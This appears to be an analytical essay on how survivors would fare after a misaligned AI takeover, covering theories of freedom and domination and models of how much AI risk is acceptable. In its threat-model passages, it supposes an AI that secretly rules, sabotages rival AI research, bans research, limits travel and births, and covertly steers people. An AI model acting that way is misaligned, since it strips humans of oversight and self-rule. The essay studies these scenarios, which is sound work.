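*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that nearly everyone already lives at the mercy of decisions they can't influence, so daily life in a world run by AIs might feel much the same. That is a reason to think most people would get used to it. The argument seems plausible for people who compare themselves mainly with their neighbours, but less so for surgeons, scientists and others who take pride in doing something important better than almost anyone else. They would lose that standing however rich the AI made them,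 and anyone who had hoped to earn it would lose the chance.

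## How free survivors would be and what freedom is worth

Someone living under an AI's rule might choose their own job, spouse and religion without anyone telling them what to do. Whether that person is free depends on the definition of freedom, because a takeover could remove at least three things that people call freedom.

- *Everyday choice* is the ability to run your own life.
- *Security against arbitrary interference* means that nobody can override your choices whenever they like. Bales uses "domination" for the lack of it, when somebody holds illegitimate power over you. Power alone isn't enough. A basketball coach decides how the players train, but with their consent and for their benefit.
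- *Collective control* is humanity's say in where civilisation goes.

An AI could leave people's everyday choices intact while ending their say in the wider civilisation and their security. Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and build a flourishing society, while AIs use the rest of the galaxy for a civilisation in which humans have no say. If those AIs could also take Earth back at any time, people would have no security either, though they might not notice for years.

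Bales mostly sets aside how bad each loss would be, but suggests losing collective control would matter less if the AIs built something morally good. AIs having more influence than humans might even be just if they had moral status and outnumbered us, though that wouldn't make it a good idea to create them.

### What an AI would forbid

An AI's strongest reason to restrict people would be to stop them from building a rival, so it would probably ban AI research. It would probably also confiscate weapons that could damage its infrastructure. Bales thinks restricting a few dangerous technologies might be enough to make humanity harmless, much as governments already keep some technologies from individuals. But a ban on AI research could spread to neuroscience, mathematics and electronics, since a discovery in any of them might help somebody build an AI.

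The AI might also limit travel. People on Earth are easy to watch, but a colony around another star could build a rival years before news of it reached the AI. An AI that wanted people to stay rich would eventually have to limit births too. If humanity had a fixed budget of 20,000 times today's energy and its population grew by 1% a year, energy per person would fall back to today's level in about 1,000 years.

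How strictly the AI controlled people would depend on its goals and its power. Bales points out that an AI with unlimited ambitions might treat even minor human interference as a threat. An AI would have the most reason to control people while it was strong enough to overpower them but still feared them or needed their work. A much stronger AI might leave them alone. Restrictions could loosen after the early years, although the ban on rival AIs would probably stay.

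### Living at another's mercy

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished *negative liberty*, the absence of interference, from *positive liberty*, roughly self-mastery. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes how a third conception, *republican liberty*, developed in response. People left alone on a preserved Earth would have almost as much negative liberty as they have now, but they would be unfree by the republican standard because the AI could interfere with them whenever it chose.

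Philip Pettit, the best-known republican philosopher, holds that you are unfree if someone can interfere arbitrarily in your choices, even if they never do. Interference is arbitrary when the person affected has no control over it. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) recounts Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it pleases. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. A kind master still dominates for the same reason, but laws needn't dominate anybody if citizens share control over the people who make them. Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye as equals.

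Robert Sparrow, whose argument Luck sets out and criticises, concludes that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because we couldn't overthrow it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why better institutions wouldn't solve this. When a human institution dominates people, republican theorists recommend changing its mandate or replacing its officials. Central banks, for example, are independent, but legislators understand enough about money to judge them and can change their instructions. If the AI's power comes from the gap in ability, no such reform is possible, and a legal right to overrule the AI is worth little if nobody could enforce it.

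Rost is discussing an AI that at least tries to do the job people gave it, which a misaligned AI that spares people wouldn't do. Rost allows that several AIs that checked each other might dominate people less, but people would then depend on a balance of power they couldn't maintain themselves.

### Whether being dominated is so bad

Luck objects that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God doesn't exist, because God would have even more power over us than a superintelligence and could interfere without our permission, however good God was. People who value freedom but would be glad if God existed therefore have to reject one of the argument's premises. Luck rejects the premise that we should want as much freedom as possible.

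Luck asks us to imagine that humanity becomes rich, decadent and frightened, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one future, humanity's AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops them. The second future is better, although the humans in it are less free. Luck concludes that we should want *optimal* freedom, meaning as much as we can have while someone is able to stop us when that is right. Parents already have this kind of power over children, and could not care for them properly without it.

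In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call this approach highly problematic if we understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if we don't. Luck defends only a ruler who would interfere for the right reasons, and isn't confident that a friendly AI would qualify. A misaligned AI would forbid whatever threatened it. Some of its rules, such as a ban on engineered plagues, might be ones a good ruler would also impose, but it would have no reason to limit itself to those.

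The comparison with God still weakens the republican case in one respect, because many religious people believe they live under a power they could never resist and don't think their lives are worse for it. But they trust that power, and survivors of a takeover would have much less reason to trust the AI.

### Contentment, ignorance and consent

A woman living in a well-run reserve might have friends, good health and work she enjoys, and not want to leave. If wellbeing depends on how life feels, she would have lost nothing. The same is true if it depends on getting what you want, provided that her wants are her own.

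*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) treats the loss of autonomy as a harm in itself, and recalls the old argument that there was no reason to free a slave who was happy. The essay *The Solved World* argues that if an AI deliberately preserves areas of life for humans to run, those areas are enclosures, however large and comfortable.

A survivor's contentment is better evidence that living in a reserve is good for her if the AI didn't produce that contentment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, counts people as disempowered when their beliefs about reality are inaccurate or their value judgments aren't authentically their own. Her satisfaction would be strong evidence if she knew the alternatives and could leave, but weak evidence if the AI had raised her to dislike the outside world. An AI that was afraid of rivals might not be willing to let her leave and see the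 alternatives for herself.

Suppose that an AI takes over in secret and acts only when someone is about to build another AI. On Pettit's view, people are unfree even though they never learn that it rules them. Yet Luck points out that benevolent aliens might already be able to interfere with us and choose not to, and he finds it suspect to wish that no such aliens existed. If we discovered them tomorrow, it would be odd to conclude that our lives so far had been much worse than we thought. In the AI case, the real loss would fall on researchers who spend their careers on projects that the AI secretly sabotages.

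A hidden ruler might also steer people constantly. *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* imagines an AI that arranges for you to sip your water at 10:04:22 rather than 10:04:25 because the earlier time is very slightly better. The post calls this a total loss of control, though not necessarily of agency.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* suggests a way to tell whether a decision is still yours. The test covers all the lives you might have led, except those in which something rewrites your brain or otherwise takes over your decisions. What you decide in the remaining lives is legitimately yours, and no superintelligence can decide it for you. The test makes sense in principle, but survivors couldn't run it, and someone would have to choose which lives to leave out. One commenter objects that people could also lose control of themselves just by deferring to the AI and never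 developing skills such as resisting short-term urges.

The AI might impose rules that people would have voted for anyway. Many would vote today to ban engineered plagues, for example. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* points out that losing the freedom to behave badly isn't always a loss, and suggests that machines might discourage us from favouring our own tribes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without controlling AI directly.

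Rost argues that communities may legitimately prefer to govern themselves even when a higher authority would get better results, because taking part in decisions has value of its own. People also change their minds. If each year they stopped agreeing with 1% of the rules they still accepted, they would accept only 37% of the original rules after a century and could not repeal the rest. Hypothetical consent therefore justifies much less if the AI never updates its rules.

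### Permanent disempowerment as the baseline

Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Parliaments could still meet and pass laws without deciding anything important.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity, even if it survives, is likely to be permanently disempowered. Factory-farmed animals and conquered peoples have suffered because others were extracting something from them. A technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no such reason to make their lives worse. If it cared about them even slightly, they would mainly lose the chance to grow much beyond a small allotment of resources. No human could ever develop into a mind as powerful as the strongest AIs, and in the very distant future humanity's resources would run out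 sooner than they would with a larger share.

A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* objects that "disempowerment" covers both a world where humans get under 1% of all income but live well and one where they are permanently poor and oppressed. The commenter thinks the first is acceptable and more or less the default.

One reply to the baseline post is that an equilibrium in which humans survive without sharing power is very fragile. If the AIs valued humans a little less, humans would die out, and if the AIs valued humans a little more, they would share power with them. That seems right if an AI has only a weak preference for keeping humans alive, but wrong if it gives them a fixed share of its resources. Anything from a trillionth to a thousandth of all resources, a billionfold range, could keep people alive without giving them much influence.

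Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans are unlikely to survive for long once AIs control the future and a growing share of its resources, even if each AI is aligned with its user. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay hopes humans might end up like well-cared-for housecats, but thinks even this would be hard to achieve and that we could go extinct instead. Both replies are mostly about whether people would survive, so they don't show that survivors would live badly.

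### Putting a number on lost freedom

An economic model can include freedom by multiplying each year's flow utility by a *quality weight* w between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.8 means a year without freedom is worth 80% as much as a free year with the same consumption. Health economists use similar weights for years spent with an illness.

Sienicki and Sienicki define a scale for human agency that, like w, runs from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). Their scale measures how much influence people have, while w measures how much losing it matters to their lives. Someone with no influence over civilisation could still have a w of 0.95.

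Alternatively, a model could ask what share x of their consumption people would give up to keep self-rule. Both methods give the same answer when

u((1 − x)C) = w × u(C)

With log utility, this becomes x = 1 − C^−(1−w). The table uses Growiec and Prettner's formula for people who live at 30 times subsistence.

| Quality weight w | Equivalent loss of consumption, θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
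| 0.9 | 29% | 52% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 49% | 72% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 90% | 94% |

With θ = 2, even a weight of 0.9 is as bad as losing three-quarters of your income. Conversely, if people would give up only 10% of their consumption to keep self-rule, the weight is about 0.97 with log utility and above 0.99 with θ = 2. Anyone who derives the weight from a survey about money therefore has to use the same θ as in the rest of the model.

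The weight also determines whether wealth could make up for lost freedom. With log utility, an unfree survivor whose consumption had risen 20,000-fold would be better off than a free person today if w was above about 0.26. The threshold rises to 0.82 with θ = 1.5 and to 0.97 with θ = 2, where even a small loss of freedom would outweigh any amount of wealth.

Multiplying utility by a weight for lost freedom oddly makes freedom worth more to the rich than to the poor, and worth nothing to someone at bare subsistence, whose utility is already zero. It also means that no loss of freedom can make a life worse than death, which some people would dispute. A model could instead subtract a fixed amount for lost freedom. With log utility, subtracting 0.68 is equivalent to multiplying by 0.8 for someone at 30 times subsistence. But at twice subsistence, subtracting 0.68 leaves almost no utility, while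 multiplying by 0.8 leaves 0.55.

A model could also count the same harm twice. Living at an AI's mercy is bad partly because the AI might one day kill you, and a model with a hazard rate already includes that. The weight on freedom should cover only what would still be bad if people knew that the AI would never harm them. Losing humanity's collective control may barely change the value of most people's own lives, since they have so little influence already. If humanity would have done something wonderful with the galaxies, a model should count that loss separately.

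### Evidence from human societies

Votes on independence offer some evidence of how much people would give up for self-rule. In 1958 France let its African territories choose between joining a new French Community and immediate independence without French support. Guinea voted overwhelmingly for independence, and France withdrew its officials and its aid. The other territories voted to join the Community, though most became independent two years later. In 1995 about three-quarters of voters in Bermuda, a rich British territory that already ran most of its own affairs, rejected independence.

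Migration is another possible source of evidence about how much people value freedom. Millions of people have moved to Gulf monarchies, where they cannot vote, because they earn much more there. Researchers could also compare how satisfied people are with their lives in democracies and in dictatorships.

None of this evidence shows precisely how much freedom is worth. Bermudians could vote again later, and most migrants can go home, whereas survivors of a takeover might have no way out. Evidence from people who gave up political control temporarily could therefore make permanent disempowerment look too mild. Comparisons with dictatorships could have the opposite bias, because dictators often rob, imprison and torture people, which an AI might not do. But human rulers need soldiers and officials to obey them, and they eventually die, so their subjects can hope to outlast them.

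Still, most people in history have lived under rulers they couldn't remove, and few of us would say that this alone made their lives barely worth living. If an AI let people make their own everyday choices and didn't manipulate them, a weight far below 1 would be hard to defend. The weight could be much lower for people it confined or constantly steered, and evidence about prisons would probably be more useful for estimating it than evidence about elections.

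## How a nonzero survivor payoff changes the acceptable risk

The best-known calculations of how much AI risk to accept assign a takeover a value of zero, as though everyone died. Replacing that zero with a realistic value raises the acceptable risk. The increase ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to enough to make even a 100% chance of takeover acceptable, depending mostly on how many people die and whose lives the calculation counts.

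### Thresholds that assume everyone dies

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the economist Charles Jones considers an AI that would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill every human as soon as people started using it. He sets the utility of death at zero and scales utility so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which matches American estimates of about $10 million for a statistical life. With nearly logarithmic utility, the AI is worth using if the chance of extinction is below 35%. The threshold falls to 4.9% with risk aversion θ = 2 and to 1.9% with θ = 3.

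Even infinite consumption would raise the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because utility has an upper limit when θ is above 1. Better medicine would raise them far more, to 29% and 26.5% if the AI also halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The limit on what consumption can add doesn't apply to extra years of life, which Jones describes as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

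Jones's results are also sensitive to how dangerous the AI is. In a simpler version of his model, each year of AI-driven growth carries a risk of extinction. If that risk is 1% a year, a planner with log utility runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity, but at 2% a year the same planner never switches the AI on.

Growiec and Prettner value the gamble at (1 − p)A, where p is the probability of misalignment and A is the value of success. The missing term is whatever people get when the AI is misaligned, which they set at zero even for disempowerment. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, their thresholds are:

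- any risk short of certainty with θ = 0.7
- 45% with log utility
- 0.28% with θ = 1.5
- about 0.001% with θ = 2.

The thresholds with θ above 1 are much lower than Jones's, largely because today's consumption is set at 47,000 times subsistence. At θ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Jones's ratio is six, which would put consumption at 16 times subsistence. Replacing 47,000 with 16 in Growiec and Prettner's equations raises the threshold from 0.28% to about 16%.

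Bostrom's threshold of 97.1% assumes that success raises life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If success raises it only to 60, the threshold is 33%. If life after success is also twice as good, the thresholds rise to 98.6% and 67% respectively, and if it is ten times as good, they rise to 99.7% and 93%. Discounting future years lowers the threshold. At 3% a year, it falls to about 44% for the 1,400-year case with no gain in quality, close to Growiec and Prettner's figure for log utility.

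### Adding survivors to the formula

All three models compare the value of developing AI successfully (A), the value of not developing it (B), and the expected survivor payoff (v). The payoff v is an average over everyone alive before the takeover, with zero for those who die. If half die and the rest live as well as they would have without AI, v is B/2.

If the probability of takeover is p, developing the AI is at least as good as not developing it when

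(1 − p)A + pv ≥ B

Moving the terms with p to one side gives A − B ≥ p(A − v), so the acceptable-risk threshold is

p* = (A − B)/(A − v)

The threshold's numerator is what people gain if the AI turns out well (A − B), and its denominator is the gap between success and takeover (A − v). With v = 0, the threshold is 1 − B/A. A positive v doesn't change the gain but shrinks the gap, which multiplies the threshold by 1/(1 − v/A). Once v reaches B, the threshold reaches 100%, because people then do at least as well on average after a takeover as they would have without AI.

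Anyone can apply this to a published threshold without rerunning the model. If p₀ is the published figure and v is a share k of B, then

p* = p₀/(1 − k(1 − p₀))

In Bostrom's 60-year case, A is 60, B is 40 and B/2 is 20, so the threshold rises from 20/60 to 20/40. The table gives the thresholds for the other cases. B/2 is a natural first guess because Greenblatt estimates that a takeover kills about half of people on average, but B/2 would be too high if survivors were also poor or unfree.

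| Model and case | v = 0 (as published) | v = B/2 | v = 0.9B | v = 0.99B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| Bostrom, 60 years | 33% | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| Jones, nearly log utility | 35% | 52% | 84% | 98% |
| Jones, θ = 2 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 34% | 84% |
| Jones, θ = 2, death rate halved | 29% | 45% | 80% | 98% |
| Jones, θ = 3 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 16% | 66% |
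| Growiec and Prettner, log utility | 45% | 62% | 89% | 99% |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.56% | 2.7% | 22% |

A nonzero survivor payoff raises low thresholds by the largest factor. When p₀ is close to zero, B is almost as large as A, and the multiplier is roughly 1/(1 − k). A survivor payoff of half of B doubles the threshold, and one of 90% multiplies it by nearly ten. But doubling 0.28% gives only 0.56%, so someone who accepts θ = 1.5 on Growiec and Prettner's scale and expects half of people to die should still reject any AI with a 1% chance of taking over.

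### Deaths matter more than poverty

The last two columns of the table describe takeovers that kill 10% or 1% of people and leave everyone else as well off as they would have been. With θ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's threshold is 2.7% if the takeover kills 10% of people and 22% if it kills 1%. So the result depends heavily on how many people the AI kills, which nobody can predict.

Poverty has much less effect in that model. Suppose the takeover kills nobody but permanently cuts everyone's consumption to a hundredth of today's level. On Growiec and Prettner's scale, people would still consume 470 times the subsistence level and keep about 96% of B, and the threshold would be about 6%. If the takeover also killed half of them, the threshold would drop to 0.54%, only slightly below the 0.56% it would be if the survivors' consumption were unchanged.

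A more modest scale makes poverty matter more, but it also raises the risk threshold calculated by assuming everyone dies. If today's consumption is 30 times subsistence and θ = 1.5, that threshold is about 11%. If instead half of people die and the rest fall to 5 times subsistence, with a quality weight of 0.9 for their lost freedom, the threshold is about 15%. This increase seems a fairer picture of what survivors add than the jump from 0.28% to 22%, which requires a takeover with almost no deaths or other losses.

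The same correction applies when the disaster comes long after an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner also calculate the minimum delay before certain extinction that would give people enough good years to make up for it. With θ = 1.5, that delay is 196 years. It falls to about 173 years if the disaster kills only half of people and leaves the others as well off as before, and to about 119 years if it kills a tenth.

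### When even a certain takeover passes

In his conclusion, Bostrom acknowledges that his 97% threshold applies to extinction, and that people might tolerate a higher probability of misaligned superintelligence because some of them could survive it. He puts the limit at "plausibly as high as 100%". Under the formula, if half of people die and the rest live the 40 years they would have had without AI, the threshold is 98.6%. It reaches 100% only if survivors gain enough, compared with life without AI, to make up for the deaths.

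In Bostrom's main case, survivors can each expect 1,400 years if the AI gives them the medicine an aligned AI would have given them. Only one person in 35 then has to survive for the average across the whole population to reach 40 years. If the medicine gives survivors only 60 years, two-thirds have to survive. Whether they got the medicine would depend on why the AI spared them.

When utility has an upper limit, extra consumption can raise v only by a limited amount. On Growiec and Prettner's scale with θ = 1.5, even infinite wealth would make a survivor's life less than 0.4% better than life without AI, so a takeover that killed 1% of people would still leave v below B.

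If a model makes a guaranteed takeover acceptable even though it kills 34 out of 35 people, the model probably leaves out something people care about. It adds up years of life, so 1,400 years for the one survivor make up for the 40 years that each of the 35 people loses. Most people would not accept that trade for their families, however well the surviving relative did.

The survivor payoff can also be negative. A commenter on the Bostrom paper objects that it ignores outcomes worse than death, such as vast numbers of people in inescapable servitude. If the average survivor's life were as far below zero as an ordinary life is above it, and nobody died, v would be −B and the threshold in the 60-year case would fall from 33% to 20%. A small chance of something much worse would also lower the threshold. For example, with a 90% chance of v = B/2 and a 10% chance of v = −4.5B, the expected v would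 be zero.

The commenter mostly fears people who align an AI to themselves and use it to rule everyone else. That danger belongs in A, because no misaligned AI has taken over in that scenario. The published models generally calculate A as if every aligned AI benefits everybody, so a realistic A might also be lower, which would reduce the threshold.

A higher threshold makes safety research only slightly less valuable. With log utility, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If takeover leaves people with v = B/2, the same calculation gives 78%. The loss from takeover is smaller when people survive, but success is still worth nearly four times as much as takeover.

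### The total view

All the thresholds so far come from comparing the lives of people much like us. On the total view, the loss from a takeover includes everyone who would have lived if humanity had settled the galaxies. According to the forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* put the number of those lives at far more than 10²³.

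Suppose an AI takes over and leaves humans a billionth of the resources they could have reached. If the number of lives is proportional to resources, at least 10¹⁴ people could still live, more than 10,000 times today's population. But v/A is only about one billionth, so the threshold for acceptable risk hardly changes.

For example, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of settling the galaxies safely without this AI. Then B is 0.8A, and the threshold is 20% if a takeover kills everyone. If the AI instead leaves survivors a billionth of everything, the threshold is 20.00000002%. It reaches 21% only if the AI leaves them nearly 5%. If humanity would otherwise stay on Earth forever, B is tiny as well, and the threshold is close to 100% whether or not anyone survives a takeover.

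If a takeover leaves eight billion people safe and content on Earth, Bostrom's person-affecting count therefore rates it about as good as no AI, while the total view rates it about as bad as extinction. Much of the disagreement about whether sparing humanity would be good news comes from this difference, and better estimates of survivors' living standards could not settle it.

Someone who takes the total view might also count the AIs. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* contrasts an AI takeover with an asteroid that leaves Earth lifeless. After a takeover, AIs would build a civilisation and might settle the galaxies themselves. The post calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". If their civilisation were worth half as much as the one humans would have built, v would be A/2, and the 20% threshold in the example would double to 40%. If it were worth more than B, any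 risk would be acceptable.

One answer is that AIs might have no experiences, so the galaxies would fill with activity that nobody enjoys. According to the post, this is a confusion about consciousness, because there is no reason why only biological brains should produce moral value. But the objection doesn't depend on biology, because conscious AIs could still use their resources for things with little value, such as paperclips. Either way, on the total view, the value of the AIs' lives matters vastly more than the welfare of the human survivors.

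A lower discount rate can reduce or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on the benefits AI brings. Jones finds that if AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk approaches zero as the effective discount rate approaches zero, because an endless future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, a very low discount rate pushes the acceptable risk above 90%, even with θ = 3, because all those future people would live longer too.

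### The dispute over Bostrom's paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom for considering only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that humanity's long-run future matters, and Häggström was shocked to see him set that future aside. Bostrom does state that his paper takes a person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later. Häggström calls this statement "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions whenever they sound reckless. He also thinks Bostrom has to answer for choosing which analysis to publish first.

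Replying to similar criticism on LessWrong, Bostrom said that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible view, though he wouldn't argue that it is the correct one. He thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He has also said that his simplest model is meant to show only when life expectancy goes up under its assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out many things that matter, including who gains and who loses. Bostrom writes in the paper that its analysis implies no particular policy.

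That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, since modelling one moral view at a time is normal in philosophy, but it works less well for some of the paper's prose. Habryka points out that the paper calls surgery the right analogy for developing superintelligence without adding "if only existing people count". A reader could easily take that for Bostrom's overall judgement.

Critics also dispute what existing people want. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand, none of which a count of healthy years captures. Häggström makes a similar point by imagining asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He doubts they would say 95%, 20%, or even 1%.

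Bostrom answers that the paper does discuss concern for relatives. He thinks its effects roughly cancel out, since an old person may want a delay for a grandchild's sake and a young person may want speed for a parent's sake. He agrees that wishes about the survival of the world belong in a separate analysis.

This objection has less force if humanity survives the takeover. In Bostrom's 60-year case, suppose people value humanity's continued existence as much as 40 more years of their own life. Adding 40 to A and to B lowers the threshold for a takeover that kills everyone from 33% to 20%. But if half of people survive and humanity continues, survivors add 20 to v and humanity's continuation adds 40, so v is 60. The threshold is then (100 − 80)/(100 − 60), or 50%, the same as when people cared only about their own years. Concern for the species is therefore a much weaker reason to fear a takeover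 that spares humanity than one that kills everyone, unless people also care about humanity governing itself.

Whether people care that much is uncertain. Bostrom says that governments put little weight on people who might exist in future millennia, and not much on foreigners alive now. Habryka replies that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people asked in the plainest way don't consider human extinction uniquely bad. These claims are compatible, since people may care a good deal about humanity continuing without giving it the overwhelming priority it has under the total view.

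Habryka also objects that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. If they had, humanity might well have died out long ago. Under Bostrom's formula, such a gamble would have been acceptable only if the chance of success was above about 3%, but in an age with almost no medicine, even a bad bet could have looked attractive to people with few years left.

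### Who would bear the deaths

Bostrom notes in a footnote that his probability of doom could also represent the expected fraction of people who die. A 97% chance that everybody dies and the certain death of 97% of people are then equivalent in the model. One critic argues that nobody decent would kill 97% of people to give the remaining 3% very long lives, and that gambling with everyone's lives is even worse because it would usually leave no future generations. Bostrom replies that there may be reasons to treat actively killing people differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are identical. He adds that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chances.

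Jones openly makes the same simplification. His planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that taking this feeling seriously could lower the thresholds.

Averages also hide conflicts between groups. Suppose everyone knows that a takeover would kill all the people in one half of the world and leave those in the other half as they are. In the 60-year case, the threshold based on the average payoff is 50%. For people in the doomed half, v is zero and the threshold is 33%. For the others, v equals B and any risk is acceptable. A planner who accepted a 45% risk based on the average would be taking a gamble that people in the doomed half should refuse.

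People also have different amounts to lose. Suppose that success adds 20 years to everyone's life and that a takeover kills everyone. Someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, but someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 25%. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want AI sooner, and that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours moving faster. Giving extra weight to people who would die in a takeover would favour more caution, but nobody can yet identify them.

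Häggström would resolve these conflicts through consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, though even he finds requiring unanimity a bit much, since it would amount to a ban. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. In his reply to Kulveit, Bostrom says that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it, just as a patient can study the odds before choosing surgery. That is true, but people can't consent to a gamble if they don't know what losing would be like. If some were told that a takeover means death and others that it means a comfortable retirement, they would be voting on different questions.

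### Waiting for a safer AI

If the risk is below the threshold, developing AI now is better than never developing it, but it may still be much worse than developing it later. B should therefore be the value of the best alternative, which could be building a safer AI in ten years.

Suppose that waiting ten years would reduce the risk of universal death to 5%. In Bostrom's main case, where success gives people 1,400 years of life, waiting gives them a life expectancy of about 1,045 years, after accounting for deaths during the wait. Raising B, the life expectancy without launching today, from 40 to 1,045 years lowers the acceptable risk of an immediate launch from 97% to about 25%. If a takeover would leave half of people alive for an ordinary 40 years, the acceptable risk rises only to about 26%, so these survivors affect it far less than the option of waiting does.

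Bostrom devotes most of his paper to this choice. In his first timing model, the yearly death rate is m₀ before AI and m₁ after a successful launch, and safety research steadily reduces an initial risk R at a rate r. Without discounting, the wait that gives people the most years of life is

t* = (1/r) ln[R(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. If the initial risk is 50% and research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%, and life expectancy, measured from today, is about 910 years instead of the 700 that people would get from launching at once. With a 3% discount rate the best wait is 11.3 years.

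When a takeover leaves people with v, replacing R with R(1 − v/A) in the formula gives the best wait. If half survive for their ordinary 40 years, v/A is 20/1,400, and the best wait shortens by about seven weeks. If the survivors also get 1,400-year lives, v/A is a half, and the best wait falls from 9.4 years to 2.8. The best wait depends on how v compares with what success would bring, so a payoff that is large compared with life today may barely change it. On the total view, v/A is near a billionth, so survivors would make no practical difference to the timing.

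Delaying AI could also lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and AI might eventually have saved many of them. The reasoning in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* clearly supports a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one. Counting deaths leads to the same conclusion, since one percentage point of extinction risk is 80 million expected deaths, while about 620 million people would die in ten years at today's rate.

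If we count only deaths, delay is harder to justify when some people would survive a takeover. If a takeover would kill everyone, a one-year delay must cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, the delay must cut the risk by about 1.6 points. This comparison leaves out any freedom or comfort the survivors would lose.

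In *The AI Dilemma*, an essay extending Jones's model, Houlden (2024) finds that modest changes can make the risk either more or less worth taking. Jones's simpler model has no growth without AI. When Houlden allows 2% a year, B rises, and in one case the best period for running a risky AI falls from 37 years to 15. But a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% often makes people worse off in the model, because it postpones the benefits of growth. The pause helps only when utility flattens out slowly, and then only if the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%.

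Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful once developers have a dangerously capable system they can test directly. In his more detailed models, the best delay after that point is often a few months or years. He warns that a pause could push development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. If a temporary pause turned into a ban, expected remaining life would fall from 1,045 years to the 40 that people have now.
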